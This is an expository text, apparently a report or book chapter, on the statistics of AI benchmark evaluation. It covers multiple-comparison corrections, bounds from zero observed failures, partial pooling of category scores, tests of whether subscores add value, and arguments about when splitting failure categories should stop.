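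Without a correction, the evaluator would flag all five. Bonferroni and Holm flag only A, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags A to D. Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, which is why *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes it as suited to exploratory work. A developer looking for things to repair can accept a few false alarms, but someone who plans to announce that a rival's model is unsafe for children should use Holm.

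*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared such methods in an audit of how models treat combinations of personal attributes, such as being transgender and heterosexual. The researchers planted effects in some datasets, so they knew which flags were correct. Holm produced almost the same flags as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects but with much lower precision. Two variants of other published methods did far worse. They raised a false alarm in every dataset with no planted effects, and only about 1% of their flags were correct.

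Corrections also make real weaknesses harder to find. Suppose a model passes 70% of items in general but only 50% in one category, which has 20 items. Without a correction, the evaluator flags the category if the model passes 10 or fewer items, which happens 59% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, the cutoff drops to 6 items, and the evaluator flags the category only 6% of the time. With 100 items in the category, the corrected test would find the weakness about four times in five. An evaluator who wants 50 trustworthy subscores therefore needs about 5,000 items, and one who has only 1,000 would do better with fewer categories.

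It isn't always obvious which tests to count together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected for the many words it tested within each comparison, but not across its models, measures and nine domains. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive and recommends hierarchical control of false discoveries for later studies. In a hierarchical procedure, the evaluator tests broad groups first and looks inside only those that show an effect. This saves many tests, but it would miss a weak subset inside a group with a good average. EvalTree avoids this problem but runs many uncorrected tests.

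The same problem affects rankings. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two rates are equal. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when the model followed the policy the researchers considered correct, and 1 in 72 when it had no such policy. The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after a Holm correction for the other safety comparisons. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 points, so the policy might cause no harm or a serious increase in failures. *PresenceBench* sensibly calls the result "hypothesis-generating" and makes no claim either way.

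### What zero failures can prove

Safety categories often have no failures at all, and the usual formula then gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. A better method is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the clean result very surprising. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

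If a model has no failures in a set of trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is called the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, that limit is about 0.1%, but it applies only to the mix of requests tested. If the 3,000 trials consist of 50 in each of 60 categories, the limit for any one category is about 6%. A model that failed 5% of requests in one category and none elsewhere would have an overall failure rate of about 0.08%, and it would pass all 50 trials in that category about 8% of the time.

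The 6% limit applies to each category separately. To be 95% confident that all 60 limits hold at once, the evaluator has to raise each to about 13%. Lowering each category's separate limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials per category, or 180,000 in total.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) correctly treats safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count". It checked an automated evaluator on 20 components where there was nothing to find, and got no false alarms. This result puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, below the 20% that the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate. Counting the components separately under different conditions gave no false alarms in 54 cases and an upper bound of 5.4%. The researchers rightly treat this second figure as descriptive, because results for one component under several conditions may not be independent.

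Repeated prompts have the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A summary by category made the models look broadly safe. But three clean answers only put an upper bound of about 63% on a prompt's failure rate, and a prompt that fails a fifth of the time gives three clean answers about half the time. The failures were also concentrated in a few prompts, so a category's result depended heavily on whether it happened to include one of them.

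Some harms are too rare for any affordable benchmark to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million requests takes about three million clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any given budget and safety threshold, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can help, because the events it counts are more common. Otherwise, the paper recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

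Evaluators who stop testing once a result looks precise need to take extra care when the result is near zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from UK AISI that stops sampling when the uncertainty interval is narrow enough, by default five points wide. In nine trial runs, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned tests and changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

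But by the rule of three, failing all 60 attempts at a dangerous task already gives an interval about five points wide, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 60 in 55% of cases. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. In this example, stopping would require about 300 failures in a row instead of 60, which the same model would produce only 5% of the time. None of the nine runs scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

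### Borrowing strength from other categories

An extreme score in a small category probably owes more to luck than the same score in a large one. Partial pooling allows for this by moving every subscore towards the average of all the categories, and moving the least certain ones furthest. *PEBS* (2026), which uses the method on human raters, gives the standard formula:

estimate = ω × own score + (1 − ω) × average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

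V is the sampling variance of the category's score, and τ² is the variance of the true scores between categories. Suppose the average is 70%, the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model scores 45% in one category. Taking V from the average pass rate, the estimates are:

| Items in the category | Weight on its own score (ω) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 57.8% |
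| 100 | 0.83 | 49.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 45.5% |

An evaluator can estimate τ² by taking the observed variance of the subscores and subtracting the variance that sampling alone would produce. With 20 items per category and a pass rate of 70%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the observed subscores have a standard deviation of 10 points, τ² is about zero and there is no sign that the categories differ. If their standard deviation is 14 points, τ is about 10.

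*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a UK AISI package that applies this idea to answers nested within items, subjects and domains. It is meant especially for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the plain averages, as expected with so much data.

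HiBayES put overall performance at about 65%, halfway between the two domains, while the plain average over all items is about 78%. The two figures weight the domains differently, and neither is wrong in itself, though Luettgau and colleagues say the plain average overestimates performance.

They also argue that a hierarchical analysis needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling does reduce false alarms, because it pulls extreme scores toward the average. But it doesn't keep the chance of a false alarm at a stated level, and the protection depends on how much the analyst assumes the categories vary. In the coding and reasoning example, the assumed spread between domains was very small, equivalent to about two points for a model scoring near 70%. Thousands of items could outweigh that assumption, but if the spread were fixed at two points, the score of a category with 20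 items would get a weight of only 4%.

Another of their rules is risky for small categories. They count two results as equivalent if the narrower uncertainty interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A category with five items has such a wide interval that it would look equivalent to almost anything. In Pilditch's safer approach, evaluators decide beforehand how small a difference has to be to count as negligible, then check whether the interval for the difference lies within that range.

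A later comparison from the HiBayES project, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, supports the general approach. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the main alternative, resampling whole clusters.

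### How pooling can hide an outlier

Partial pooling works well when the categories resemble one another, and badly for the one that doesn't. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition. Pooling lowers a category's expected squared error only if

(true score − average)² < V × (1 + ω) / (1 − ω).

Pooling improves the estimate for the 20-item category above only if the model's true success rate there is within about 17 points of the average. If the true rate is 45%, which is 25 points below the average, pooling makes the estimate worse.

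Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug works for most patients but not for one group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials in which the drug had no effect in one subgroup. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 means no effect and negative numbers mean a benefit. The last two columns concern whichever subgroup looked worst in each simulated trial:

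| Method | Average error in the unaffected subgroup | 95% intervals that contained its true effect | Trials where it was correctly ranked worst | Average error for the subgroup ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.00 | 95% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Partial pooling (one version) | −0.09 | 93% | 63% | 0.11 |
| Full pooling | −0.39 | 15% | – | – |

Full pooling made the drug seem to cut risk by about a third in the subgroup where it had no effect. Partial pooling was slightly biased in the same direction but was better at finding that subgroup. Without pooling, small subgroups often looked worst by chance, and looked much worse than they were. Moderate pooling may therefore help an evaluator find the weakest category, even though it makes the weakness look milder.

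*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) reviews methods that limit the harm by pooling less when subgroups differ a lot, or by pooling only subgroups with similar results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between the subdomains of a domain but treats the domains as independent. An evaluator could do the same by pooling algebra with geometry while keeping both apart from weapons. For a severe harm, it is best to publish the raw count next to any pooled estimate and base the decision on the raw count, because five weapon recipes in 50 attempts are alarming however well the model behaves elsewhere.

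### Does a subscore add anything to the total?

A precise subscore can still be redundant. If chemistry and physics scores always rise and fall together, the total score may predict a student's chemistry ability better than the chemistry score does, because the total includes more questions. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned this comparison between subscore and total into a test that the testing industry now uses widely.

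The test uses two ideas. A true subscore is the score that an examinee would average over endless equivalent versions of the same section. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between examinees, and it also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. A subscore has added value if it estimates the true subscore more accurately than the total does. This happens when

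reliability of subscore > (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × reliability of total.

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total score has a reliability of 0.92. If their true scores correlate at 0.95, the squared correlation times the total's reliability is 0.95² × 0.92 = 0.83. This is higher than 0.70, so the total predicts the true subscore better than the observed subscore does, and the subscore should not be reported. If the true scores correlate at 0.75, the product is only 0.52, and the subscore is worth reporting. The product equals the subscore's reliability at a correlation of about 0.87.

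Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the test to an exam for American primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Reliability of the subscore | Right-hand side of the test | Added value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language | 0.71 | 0.72 | no |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | no |
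| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | no |

To test shorter sections, they divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent tests, with 10 questions per subject. On the first test, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, so a teacher would naturally have told them to study science. On each of the other two tests, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates had scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, and only about half of them did better in science when tested again. A candidate's total on the second test also predicted the first science score better (correlation 0.50) than the second science score did (0.42).

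When a subscore fails, the evaluator can add items, merge it with a related category or combine it with the total. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) recommends the utility index, which is equivalent to Haberman's test but also gives how many more items the subscore needs. To raise its reliability from 0.70 to a required 0.83, for example, a subscore needs about twice as many items.

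Taking a weighted average of the subscore and the total works like partial pooling. On the teachers' exam, these averages had accuracies of 0.79 to 0.87 on the same scale, higher than either the subscore or the total achieved in any subject. But they are hard to explain, because a candidate's science result depends partly on their reading performance.

The choice of method can affect whether a category appears to deserve its own score. Wedman and Lyrén applied seven methods to a Swedish university admissions test, and all of them supported reporting the two main section scores. For the smaller subtests, the results ranged from none being good enough to report to almost all, depending on the method. Wedman and Lyrén prefer Haberman's method and the utility index because these have the firmest theoretical basis.

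### How often subscores pass

Most educational subscores have no added value. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, surveyed exams in actual use. Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, counts 94 subtests in the 25 exams Sinharay surveyed, only 16 (17%) of which had added value. No subtest with fewer than 20 marks did. In 16 of the 25 exams, no subscore had added value, although subscores were still published for several of them. Sinharay's simulations suggest that to have added value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85.

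Benton's own calculations support a stricter standard. In data from 17,786 English pupils aged about 16, true ability in biology, chemistry and physics correlated at about 0.9. Separate scores for the three sciences became worthwhile only once each science had 60 marks. For a 180-mark exam in a single subject, Benton recommends at least 30 marks per subscore and says 50 or 60 may be necessary in practice.

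Experts can also see distinctions that never appear in the results. A committee designing a test of computer and information skills identified seven areas of performance. Factor analysis found only one factor, so the test reports a single score.

In the codebook for their review, Bean and colleagues recorded whether each AI benchmark gave subscores, meaning scores for any subset of its items, such as a level of difficulty. They recorded yes 363 times and no 91 times, so about 80% did, but few used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. This suggests that many benchmark builders publish subscores without checking them. It doesn't show that most of the subscores are worthless, since benchmarks often have far more items than a school exam.

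### When the examinees are a few dozen related models

The result of Haberman's test depends on which models are evaluated. In a category with 100 items and an average score of 70%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the models range from very weak to very strong, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 20 points, the subscore's reliability is 0.95. If the same items are given only to leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability falls to 0.30. A buyer choosing between leading models would therefore learn little from the subscore.

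A wide range of models also raises the correlations between categories, which weakens the case for scoring them separately. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that six benchmarks from a public leaderboard were all very strongly related to one common factor. This suggests separate scores would add little to a ranking of those models. But the single factor fitted the data poorly, with an error index of 0.30 where analysts usually want less than about 0.08, so it did not capture everything the benchmarks measured. Evaluators should run the test on the models they want to compare.

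The small number of models is an even bigger problem. Haberman's method treats the estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticises it for ignoring sampling variability, and Sinharay (2019) had already shown how to use standard statistical tests to decide whether a subscore has added value. With tens of thousands of human candidates, the uncertainty is often small. With 40 models, an observed correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval from about 0.77 to 0.93, even if the models are unrelated and the scores contain no measurement error. In the example with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.92, the right-hand side of the test could then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.80, which is too wide a range to tell whether the subscore passes.

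Related models widen the uncertainty further. If the 40 models come from eight developers and each developer's models behave much alike, the data may tell the evaluator little more than results from eight independent models would. The interval for the same correlation would then run from about 0.43 to 0.98. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with each developer's models left out in turn. If leaving out one family changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that family, and the evaluator shouldn't present the category as distinct in general.

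AI evaluators can give a model thousands of extra questions, which schools can't do because pupils get tired. As the number of items grows, the reliabilities of the subscore and the total both approach 1, and Haberman's condition then requires only that their true scores don't correlate perfectly. If the true scores correlate at 0.95, the subscore fails when its reliability is 0.70, but passes when its reliability is 0.95 and the total's is 0.99, since 0.95² × 0.99 is only 0.89. With enough items, almost any category will pass, including ones too similar to the total to change anybody's decision, so passing doesn't show that a distinction is important.

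### Using a subscore that fails the test

A developer might object that Haberman's test measures whether a subscore helps to tell examinees apart, while the developer wants to know what to fix in one model. Suppose every model scores about 30 points lower on trigonometry than on the rest of mathematics. The trigonometry subscore has no added value, because anyone who knows a model's total and the usual gap can predict it. But the developer can still learn from it that trigonometry is a weak area, and training on trigonometry might help all of the models.

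This objection is right about repair, where the important questions are whether the subscore is precise enough and whether acting on it works. Haberman's test is more relevant to a public comparison that readers might use to choose one model for law and another for medicine. An evaluator also shouldn't drop a severe category just because it fails the test.

Subscores still need to be precise when they are used to decide what to improve. The teaching candidates who seemed weak in science after 10 questions would often have studied the wrong subject. Sinharay and colleagues also found little evidence that feedback from subscores improves students' later results. The evidence is somewhat better for AI, since training aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree reported helped more than general training. A developer can also catch mistakes easily, by retesting a category with a doubtful subscore on a few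 hundred fresh items before paying for training data, and by measuring after training whether its score rose more than the scores in other categories.

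## Why there is always another distinction to draw

A category that passes all these tests can still be divided. If a model fails 30% of its algebra items, a developer can ask which kinds of items it fails, then ask the same question within each kind. Several arguments suggest that this process has no natural end. They prove different things, and some matter less in practice than they seem to.

### Counting the subgroups

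Suppose an evaluator records ten yes-or-no attributes for every item, such as whether it contains a table, involves money or exceeds 100 words. To define a subgroup, the evaluator decides for each attribute whether to require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore it. This gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible subgroups, excluding the combination that ignores every attribute and so covers the whole test. With twenty attributes, there are about 3.5 billion.

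An evaluation can be split surprisingly far before its subgroups run short of items. If 10,000 items divide evenly, the 1,024 narrowest subgroups have only about ten each. But a subgroup that fixes six of the ten attributes has about 156, and 26,024 of the 59,048 subgroups are at least that large.

The number of subgroups is also less of a problem than their rarity. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain that the data needed to make predictions match the observed rates in many groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also grows with the rarity of the smallest one. A standard worst-case bound gives an idea of the sizes. To be 95% confident that the measured failure rates in all M subgroups are within 10 points of the true rates, it is enough to have

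n = ln(2M / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²)

items in each. That is about 184 items for a single subgroup and 734 for each of 59,048, so the huge increase in subgroups only quadruples the items per subgroup. The hard part is finding 734 items for every one of the narrowest combinations, which takes about 750,000 in total. The 20 subgroups that fix a single attribute need fewer than 700 between them.

The count also includes distinctions across which the model's performance doesn't differ. Even if a model is equally good at everything, testing each subgroup at the 5% level will make up to about 2,950 of them look weak by chance. With this many subgroups, a search for one more weak subgroup will nearly always succeed, but that is no reason to believe the weakness is real.

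### Four failures and sixteen groupings

An evaluator might hope to avoid this by simply putting similar failures together. The trouble is that similarity depends on what the evaluator has already decided to compare. Take four failures by a model whose developer had predicted wrong sums on long questions and wrong facts on short ones:

| Failure | What went wrong | Question | Developer's forecast |
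|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong sum | Long | Expected |
| B | Wrong sum | Short | Surprising |
| C | Wrong fact | Long | Surprising |
| D | Wrong fact | Short | Expected |

A category can include any set of failures, so four failures (A, B, C and D) allow 2⁴ = 16 categories, counting the empty one. A and B are together in four of them (AB, ABC, ABD and ABCD), and every other pair also shares four. With n failures, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² categories, because each of the remaining n − 2 failures can be in or out. If we measure similarity by the number of shared categories, every pair of failures is equally similar.

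This is the ugly duckling theorem, named after Andersen's story because, by this measure, a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans are.

Nobody would use a category like ABD, but ruling it out takes a rule about which categories are sensible, and the evaluator has to choose that rule. One possible rule allows only categories that a single attribute defines, but the result then depends on which attributes the evaluator uses. If they are what went wrong and the length of the question, A and C have length in common, while A and D have nothing in common. If the evaluator replaces length with the forecast (whether the developer expected what went wrong), A now shares an attribute with D instead of C. Both descriptions contain the same information, because what went wrong and the forecast together determine the length.

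*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats Watanabe's theorem and a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman as cases of a more general result. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later. Similarly, a model's past results fit "passes questions about tax" and "passes questions about tax until the rules change in April" equally well.

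The theorem assumes that every possible category has equal weight, but evaluators have good reasons to give some more weight than others. If failures count as similar when the same fix would prevent them, A and B belong together because a calculator would help with both. The theorem shows that the failures alone cannot determine these weights. Automated methods also depend on a choice of weights, though it is less visible. EvalTree, for instance, measures similarity with an embedding model, whose training determined which phrases count as close.

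Nor does the theorem prove that splitting is endless. Four failures never have more than 16 categories, however long anyone looks.

### One case, several failure rates

Choosing the relevant attributes still may not settle what to expect in a particular case. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a model is to get a certain question wrong, and the question is about a drug dose, is in Portuguese and contains a table. The model fails 2% of dosage questions, 12% of questions in Portuguese and 30% of questions with tables, and all three rates apply to this question.

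Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert, adapting a definition from Alan Hájek, say it arises when a case belongs to two classes that have different rates and neither class contains the other.

The hospital could combine the attributes and count only Portuguese dosage questions with tables, but it may have just four of those. Adding the name of the drug may leave none. Each added attribute makes the class more relevant to the question but leaves less evidence about how often the model fails. The narrowest class contains only the question itself, and nobody knows its failure rate until the model has answered it.

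Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a former Boy Scout or a Canadian.

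We can work out from these numbers that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap. Only 10 people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If 20 people had paid, we couldn't tell whether he was one of them. An evaluator with conflicting rates should likewise check what the rates imply together before collecting data on a narrower class.

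Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't remove the problem for a single case, but they argue that it shrinks when somebody makes many predictions. Suppose one forecast of a model's failures relies on subject and another on language, and each matches the observed failure rate in every class anyone has checked. In the group of cases where the first forecast is more than five points below the second, the average forecasts also differ by more than five points, so at least one of them must be more than 2.5 points away from the group's true failure rate. The evaluator measures that rate, corrects whichever forecast is wrong, and repeats the process, including for cases where the first forecast is higher.

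As long as the groups aren't tiny, each correction lowers a forecast's average squared error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that two fairly good forecasts would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 results to agree within five points on 95% of cases.

This is a good answer to the worry that splitting never ends, at least for someone who cares about average performance. Where the forecasts disagree, there is another distinction worth drawing, and splitting can stop when disagreements are rare. But the forecasts may still differ greatly on the other 5% of cases, and dangerous requests are usually much rarer than that. The two forecasts can also agree but be wrong about a class that nobody has checked.

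### Endless failures and finite lists of fixes

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, ask whether a developer could ever finish a list of what goes wrong. They separate four things that people often confuse:

- failure events, the individual errors that a test records
- named categories, the labels researchers choose for them, such as the 17 in ErrorAtlas
- underlying modes, the real clusters of failures, which the categories only approximate and nobody can observe directly
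- fixes, such as letting the model run Python code or look up documents.

A new category doesn't always need a new fix. Letting a model run Python removes calculation mistakes from arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates. A developer could split those five categories into fifty and the same fix would still work.

Their negative result concerns uses without limits, such as a chatbot that anyone can ask anything. Suppose new kinds of failure keep appearing for ever, and no fix for an earlier kind works on a later one. Then no finite list of fixes can cover them all, because at least one fix on the list would have to work on two different kinds. (The condition in the paper is stricter, and too strict. It requires that no finite list covering the earlier failures also covers the new one, but if the new failure has a fix, anyone could add it to the list.)

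Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that this follows almost by definition and doesn't prove that any real use produces endless kinds of failure. The assumption about fixes is also a strong one, since a more capable model may avoid failures that nobody has seen yet.

The result is about kinds of failure, not how often they occur. If the most common kind causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, fixing the ten most common kinds removes all but about 0.1% of failures, even though infinitely many kinds remain. That would be excellent for a homework helper, but for a model that might help build a weapon, the remaining 0.1% could include the only failure that matters.

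### The price of five more categories

Even if the list of categories is finite, finding the last few may be too expensive. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that within one use, the number of categories q found after T observed failures grows no faster than the logarithm of T:

q ≤ A + σ ln T, which rearranges to T ≥ e^((q − A) / σ).

A and σ are constants for that use. Finding five more categories multiplies the minimum number of failures by e^(5/σ). With σ = 1.85, that is about 15, and for ten more categories it is about 220. A team that found its present categories in 1,000 failures would need 15,000 to find five more and 220,000 to find ten more. These are minimums, and they estimate the number actually needed only if categories turn up as fast as the formula allows.

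Arbuzov and colleagues calculated the value 1.85 from the final size of ErrorAtlas, 17 categories from roughly 10,000 failures, by setting A to zero and dividing 17 by ln 10,000. The calculation doesn't use data on how categories accumulated, and a single point determines the slope of a line only if the line's starting point is assumed. If ten categories had been obvious from the beginning (A = 10), σ would be 0.76, and five more categories would take about 720 times as many failures.

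Other published lists give values of σ down to 0.87. Arbuzov and colleagues also consider a power law, q = KTᵇ, the kind of curve that describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. From the same sort of final counts, they roughly estimate b at 0.24 to 0.32. Starting from 17 categories, the choice of curve makes an enormous difference to how many times as many failures a team would need:

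| Assumed growth | Five more categories | Ten more categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | 15 times | 220 times |
| Logarithmic, σ = 0.87 | 310 times | 98,000 times |
| Power law, b = 0.32 | 2.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Power law, b = 0.24 | 2.9 times | 6.9 times |

A manager might well pay to collect 2.2 times as many failures but would never pay for 98,000 times as many. All these curves support the weaker claim that later categories are harder to find than earlier ones. The "15 times" figure is a guess.

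The final counts may also depend more on the researchers than on the models. People who build such lists merge categories until the list is short enough to use. ErrorAtlas may have seventeen labels because that number was convenient, and there could be far more underlying modes.

Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has published the measurement that would help here. It would involve drawing random samples of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 failures from a single use and counting the categories in each. Each doubling of the sample would add about 1.3 categories on the logarithmic curve with σ = 1.85, but would increase the total by about a quarter on the power law with b = 0.32. The two curves would be easy to tell apart, provided the same labellers handled every sample and didn't merge categories more aggressively on the larger ones.

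### Where accident investigators stop

Safety engineers faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the nurse misread the label. The nurse misread it because two labels looked alike, which happened because the hospital had changed to a cheaper supplier after a budget cut. Since each cause has its own cause, Rasmussen (1991) points out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the cause of an accident depends on a pragmatic stop rule.

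Investigators seldom write this rule down. In practice, they stop when the information runs out, when they reach something abnormal but familiar, or when they find something they know how to fix. What counts as familiar or fixable depends on the investigator. Even if they all have the facts right, a lawyer looking for someone to blame may stop at the nurse, a pharmacist at the labels, and a hospital manager at the supplier.

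This also happens outside accidents. Tsiperman (2019), in *Stochastic model of business process decomposition*, notes that anyone describing a task could go on to describe its physiology, then its chemistry, then its physics. A description for a company's director stops before the manufacture of individual parts, which a shop foreman needs to know about.

Stopping at a familiar explanation is the riskier habit. An evaluator who sees a chatbot give a wrong dose may label it "hallucination" when the cause was a scanned table whose columns had shifted. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), hospital investigations often stop at human error without looking for its causes, which makes the resulting safety measures less effective.

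Stopping at something fixable is better, but it favours whatever is easiest to fix. *It's time to step it up*, an article on healthcare investigations, cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most of the proposed solutions were training, process changes or reminders of existing policy, which safety researchers consider weak. The equivalent for a language model is adding a sentence to its instructions. That may be the right fix, but the person who writes the instructions will propose it more often than the person who trains the model.

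Rasmussen also noted that engineers testing a new design face the same question, because they have to decide when to stop varying the test conditions. An evaluator who keeps adding languages, user types and tools to a safety test also has to decide when to stop.

### What it costs to keep splitting

The most obvious drawback is delay. If reading and labelling a failure takes five minutes, 1,000 failures take about 83 hours, and 15,000 take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the new categories would describe one that is no longer in use.

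Finer categories can also leave no team responsible for a problem. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 8% of customers, and the company requires a team to act on any problem that affects more than 1%. If the evaluator reports the wrong answers as one category, a team has to act. If the evaluator divides them into 40 categories of 0.2% each and shares those among eight teams, no category reaches the threshold, so no team has to act even though 8% of customers still get wrong answers.

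Causes can also be traced further back, and each step can bring in another party, such as the supplier of a search tool, a document's author or the user who worded the question badly. All of them may have contributed, but if the list is long enough, each can blame the others.

The hardest problem to notice with drawing more distinctions is that they can be used to explain failures away. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, after accidents in aviation, medicine and other industries, the people involved commonly blame unreliable individuals for undermining a system that "otherwise worked as designed". The system keeps its good record because they treat every accident as one person's exceptional mistake.

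An AI developer can explain away a model's failures by putting them in new categories. Suppose a model fails 12 of 200 medical questions, or 6%. The developer looks at each failure and finds that some questions were ambiguous, some involved rare drugs and some mixed two languages. Each explanation may be true. But if the developer then excludes these 12 cases as special, the model has passed all of the remaining 188.

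The developer's mistake was to look for special circumstances only among the failures. Suppose 60 of the 200 questions are ambiguous, involve rare drugs or mix languages, and the model passed 48 of them. It then fails 20% of such questions, which is worth knowing, but it still fails 6% of the time for a user who asks the same mix of questions as the full set. An evaluator who wants to introduce a special category should apply its definition to the passes as well, and then check on new questions whether the model fails more often in that category.

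It is legitimate to exclude the puzzle about Ibrahim's dogs, because it had lost a clause in translation and a reader could see this without knowing how any model had answered. Questions about rare drugs should stay in, because patients take these drugs and a hospital needs the model to handle them.

At the extreme, every failure gets its own category. Each past failure then has a perfectly accurate explanation, but none of these explanations helps anyone predict the next failure.

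### Failures that recur

The best reply to all this is that failures repeat. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a developer who fixes the use in advance faces a much smaller problem than one who tries to cover everything. Fixing the use means specifying the topic, the kinds of input, the users, the documents and tools, the rules, the task length, the standard for an acceptable answer and the time period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different use from reviewing contracts from several.

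Wen and colleagues studied 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found that two types of error made up 86.35% of the failures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger type, at 63.64%, was the "assertion error", which on such a benchmark mostly means that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. That can happen for many reasons. The other type, the "name error", is a much better example. It occurs when a program uses a name that it hasn't defined, often because the model's code didn't load a library. Name errors made up 22.7% of failures, and a targeted repair reduced that to 2.3%.

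Arithmetic is similar. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, calculation errors caused 30% of a model's failures on school mathematics problems. When the model wrote programs to do the calculations, that share fell to zero, and almost all the remaining failures came from faulty reasoning or misunderstanding the question. If one fix removes all the failures in a category, the category is real enough for a developer's purposes.

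Arbuzov and colleagues approximate the share of failures in the m most common of C categories as ln m / ln C. With 17 categories, the top three should contain 39% of failures. In ErrorAtlas they contain 36%, which is reasonably close. If each fix completely removes one category, the formula implies that removing half of the failures takes five fixes and removing 90% takes 13. The first few fixes clearly remove the most failures each, but the rest aren't negligible.

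Clustering of this kind is a good practical answer to the counting argument. If a handful of causes produces most of the failures, the developer can work on those causes instead of examining thousands of possible subgroups. Clustering also makes the result about endless failures less worrying, because that result applies only where new kinds of failure keep appearing. But it is still an assumption that a particular use has a limited number of kinds, and Arbuzov and colleagues haven't tested it on AI agents or on long, multi-step tasks, where new kinds may appear faster.

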